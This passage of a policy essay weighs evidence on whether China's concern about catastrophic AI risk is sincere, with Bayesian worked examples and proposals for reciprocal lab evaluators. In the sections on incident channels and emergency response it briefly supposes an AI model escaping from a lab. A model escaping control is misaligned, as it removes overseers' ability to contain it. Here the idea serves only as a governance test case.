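These predictions are judgements, and a hawk or an advocate might want to change some of them. They are useful if both sides agree on them before the events happen.

Several of these observations would help to show that Beijing's concern is more than a tactic, but not that it would accept limits. A government that ranked growth first might still pay for safety research, send good engineers to Geneva and warn its own officials, yet an agreement to slow down would fail under it. The best evidence that such an agreement could work would be Beijing accepting inspection, or giving up a valuable model it could have released or used.

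Texts written only for officials would be unusually good evidence of what China's leaders believe, because their writers would not be trying to impress foreigners. The study guide to the Third Plenum Decision comes closest so far, though foreigners could read it. Public debate in China is a poor substitute. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) attributes its quietness to "control, not consent", so the lack of public opposition to AI does not show that Chinese people, or even officials, are calm about it.

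A secret programme would hurt the advocates' case most if it were discovered after Beijing had signed a limit. Before then, even a government that feared catastrophic AI risk might run one to guard against an American breakthrough.

The last row of the table would be the clearest test of the trailing-power argument, but China may never take the overall lead. Outsiders can run a smaller test now, because China already leads in downloads of open-weight models. Xi has proposed an open-source initiative but has not asked for common limits on releasing these models. This is only modest evidence against the view that Beijing is willing to accept limits where it leads, because some Chinese developers sincerely think open models are safer.

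### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing's concern is sincere and a 60% chance that it is tactical. She decides that China would send model testers and security officials to the next two rounds of talks with probability 0.6 if it were sincere and 0.3 if it were not. (All the probabilities here are invented.) If they come, her estimate becomes

0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.42, or about 57%.

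If the specialists don't come, she has to use the probabilities of their absence, 0.4 and 0.7, and her estimate falls to about 28%. An advocate who would raise her estimate if they came must therefore lower it if they don't.

She has learned less about the chance of an agreement than the rise to 57% suggests. Suppose her original 40% combined a 15% chance that Beijing was willing to be bound by an agreement and a 25% chance that its concern was sincere but outranked by other priorities. If either kind of government had a 60% chance of sending specialists, seeing them arrive raises the chance that Beijing is willing only from 15% to about 21%.

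She would learn much more if Beijing accepted inspection. Suppose a willing government would accept it with probability 0.3, an outranked one with probability 0.03 and a tactical one with probability 0.01. Acceptance would raise her estimate of the chance that Beijing was willing to be bound from 15% to about 77%. A refusal would lower it only to about 11%, because most willing governments would also refuse. A refusal would therefore give hawks little new evidence, and its small effect would not be a reason for advocates to be optimistic.

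### Statements from one campaign

Four items on MIRI's list are steps in one diplomatic campaign, which an observer could easily count several times. China's 2023 initiative supported talks on an international body for AI. In July 2025 Li Qiang called for a global AI governance framework with "broad consensus", and the foreign ministry's action plan asked for a "widely recognized" safety framework. A year later Xi wanted a "consensus-based" one. Two of the four items came from the same conference.

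Suppose a sincere government would start such a campaign with probability 0.6 and a tactical one with probability 0.3. The first statement then raises the observer's estimate that the government is sincere from 40% to 57%, as the specialists did. Treating the other three statements as independent evidence of the same strength would raise it to 91%.

But officials may repeat the line whether the government is sincere or tactical. If each later statement has a probability of 0.95 under a sincere government and 0.9 under a tactical one, all three together raise her estimate only from 57% to about 61%. A statement that an official made at some risk to his position would deserve more weight.

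### Events that each side explains afterwards

The safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 had little effect on the dispute, because each side could interpret it to fit its existing beliefs. Scott Singer saw a "strong similarity" between the pledge and international thinking about safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project, which quotes him, calls the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence".

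Either reading could be right, but neither writer had published a prediction that the pledge could contradict. A hawk who explains afterward that a tactical government would have signed too is raising the probability of the pledge under his own hypothesis. If he raises it to the probability the advocate assigned under a sincere government, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 and the pledge gives neither side a reason to change its view.

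The remedy is to write the probabilities down in advance. The ChinaTalk writers did part of this when they published odds on how China would release a model as capable as Mythos, but they did not estimate how likely each outcome was under each motive. If a hawk and an advocate both filled in the table with numbers, they could check in two years which of them had been more surprised by events.

The two sides might also find they disagree less than they thought. For example, if both thought a secret state programme was likely under every hypothesis, neither could keep citing one as proof of its view.

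### What outsiders could see within two years

Release decisions will probably be the earliest test. Mythos alarmed Washington in spring 2026, so if Chinese labs are about nine months behind, one of them should match it around the start of 2027. Outsiders would then see whether the lab published the weights and might learn whether officials had intervened.

New testing rules would be even easier to observe, because Chinese regulators have to publish a rule for companies to follow it. They could build on work by Shanghai AI Lab, which in July 2025 tested 18 models for seven kinds of frontier risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. If mandatory registration still included no such test by the end of 2028, a lack of expertise would be a poor explanation.

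Observers should also learn who is on China's delegations. Xinhua describes the September 2026 exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade, met US Treasury Secretary Bessent. This suggests that Beijing treats AI partly as a trade matter, but Washington's choice of Bessent suggests that it does too.

Attendance at talks is, by itself, limited evidence that China's leaders fear catastrophic AI risk. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can attend to learn the same about the United States. A cancelled round would also be ambiguous. Pakistan Today's *US-China AI dispute threatens safety dialogue* (2026) reported in July that a dispute over Chinese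 models and possible American sanctions could derail the September talks. That dispute would have been enough to explain a Chinese withdrawal. The talks went ahead, which is mild evidence that both governments wanted something from them.

Outsiders may find it harder to see how the governments use their channel for reporting incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposed channel as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Under that threshold, Beijing could decide that it need not report a model that escaped from a lab but did no damage. If it reported such an escape anyway, and American officials disclosed the report, cooperation advocates would have some of their best evidence yet.

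Observers can check whether Beijing is preparing for an AI accident before one happens. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* says that in official Chinese usage, "emergency response" also covers early detection and reducing risks beforehand. If Beijing were serious about this, it would give a named agency the power to shut down a model, require labs to report escapes, and hold drills. Outsiders could probably see at least the first two, because companies would need to know about them.

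An increase in Chinese papers on frontier safety would be stronger evidence of official concern if the state had paid for the research and other AI research had grown more slowly. Observers could check both by comparing what Chinese funders offer for safety with what they offer for more capable models, though funding is harder to see than the research itself.

The remaining observations may take more than two years to make. Outsiders would probably learn about a secret programme or an internal warning only from spies or defectors. Biopreparat operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik described it to the British.

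### Offers that only a concerned government would accept

Rather than wait for Beijing to act, Washington could make an offer that would be worth accepting only for a government that feared catastrophic AI risk. Many obvious offers fail this test because a government seeking only tactical advantage would accept them too.

If China accepted American safety technology, that would not show that its leaders fear catastrophic AI risk, because a government that wanted stronger AI and had no such fear would also accept help in making its systems controllable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that China would be more likely to use reliable, controllable AI in military and other critical systems, which could make it a more formidable competitor. The United States faced a similar choice over whether to share the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised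 use of nuclear weapons. American policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had the locks, and decided not to share them.

How much an offer reveals also depends on its subject. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, suggests that the renewed dialogue use the categories of the International AI Safety Report: misuse by groups outside government, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society. An agreement on misuse would reveal little, because almost any government would agree to fight terrorists. An agreement on malfunctions would reveal more, because each side would have to admit failures in its own labs. But either side could promise to report failures and then stay silent, so the offer would also need a part that the other side could observe from the start.

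Anthropic has let evaluators into its offices, and Amodei says a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry. Washington could offer to require such evaluators in every leading American lab if Beijing required Chinese evaluators in Chinese labs. Specialists from each country could then question the other's evaluators before a lab used its most capable model internally. The Party would not have to let foreigners into its companies, so secrecy would be a weaker excuse for refusing.

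As a rough illustration, suppose the exposure and delay would do Beijing 3 units of harm, the diplomatic goodwill would be worth 1 unit, and the reduction in danger would be worth 4 units to a government that feared catastrophe and nothing to one that did not. Only a government that feared catastrophe would accept, because its benefits would total 5 units, while the other government's would total 1.

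| Government | Offer alone | With looser chip controls worth 5 | If Beijing expects half the safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to be bound | +2 | +7 | 0 |
| Sincere but outranked (puts the cost at 6) | −1 | +4 | −3 |
| Tactical | −2 | +3 | −2 |

Only the willing government would accept the plain offer. If Washington also offered to loosen chip controls, all three would accept, and outsiders would learn nothing about their motives. A negotiator might still add the concession to get a useful agreement signed, but an analyst would want Washington to try the plain offer first.

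The last column is the main reason to be careful about how to interpret a refusal. If Beijing expected American labs to evade half of the requirement, even the willing government would have no clear reason to sign. Recent American policy gives Beijing grounds for doubt. In September, Trump acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and he said that winning the race would help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

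Some Chinese observers argue that if the United States were truly worried about frontier AI, it would first strengthen its rules at home instead of racing ahead, Geopolitechs reports. The argument is fair, but it applies equally to Beijing, which also has no mandatory test for catastrophic risk. Washington could make its offer much more informative by requiring evaluators in American labs before asking China for anything. If Beijing still refused and suggested no alternative, cooperation advocates would find its position harder to defend.
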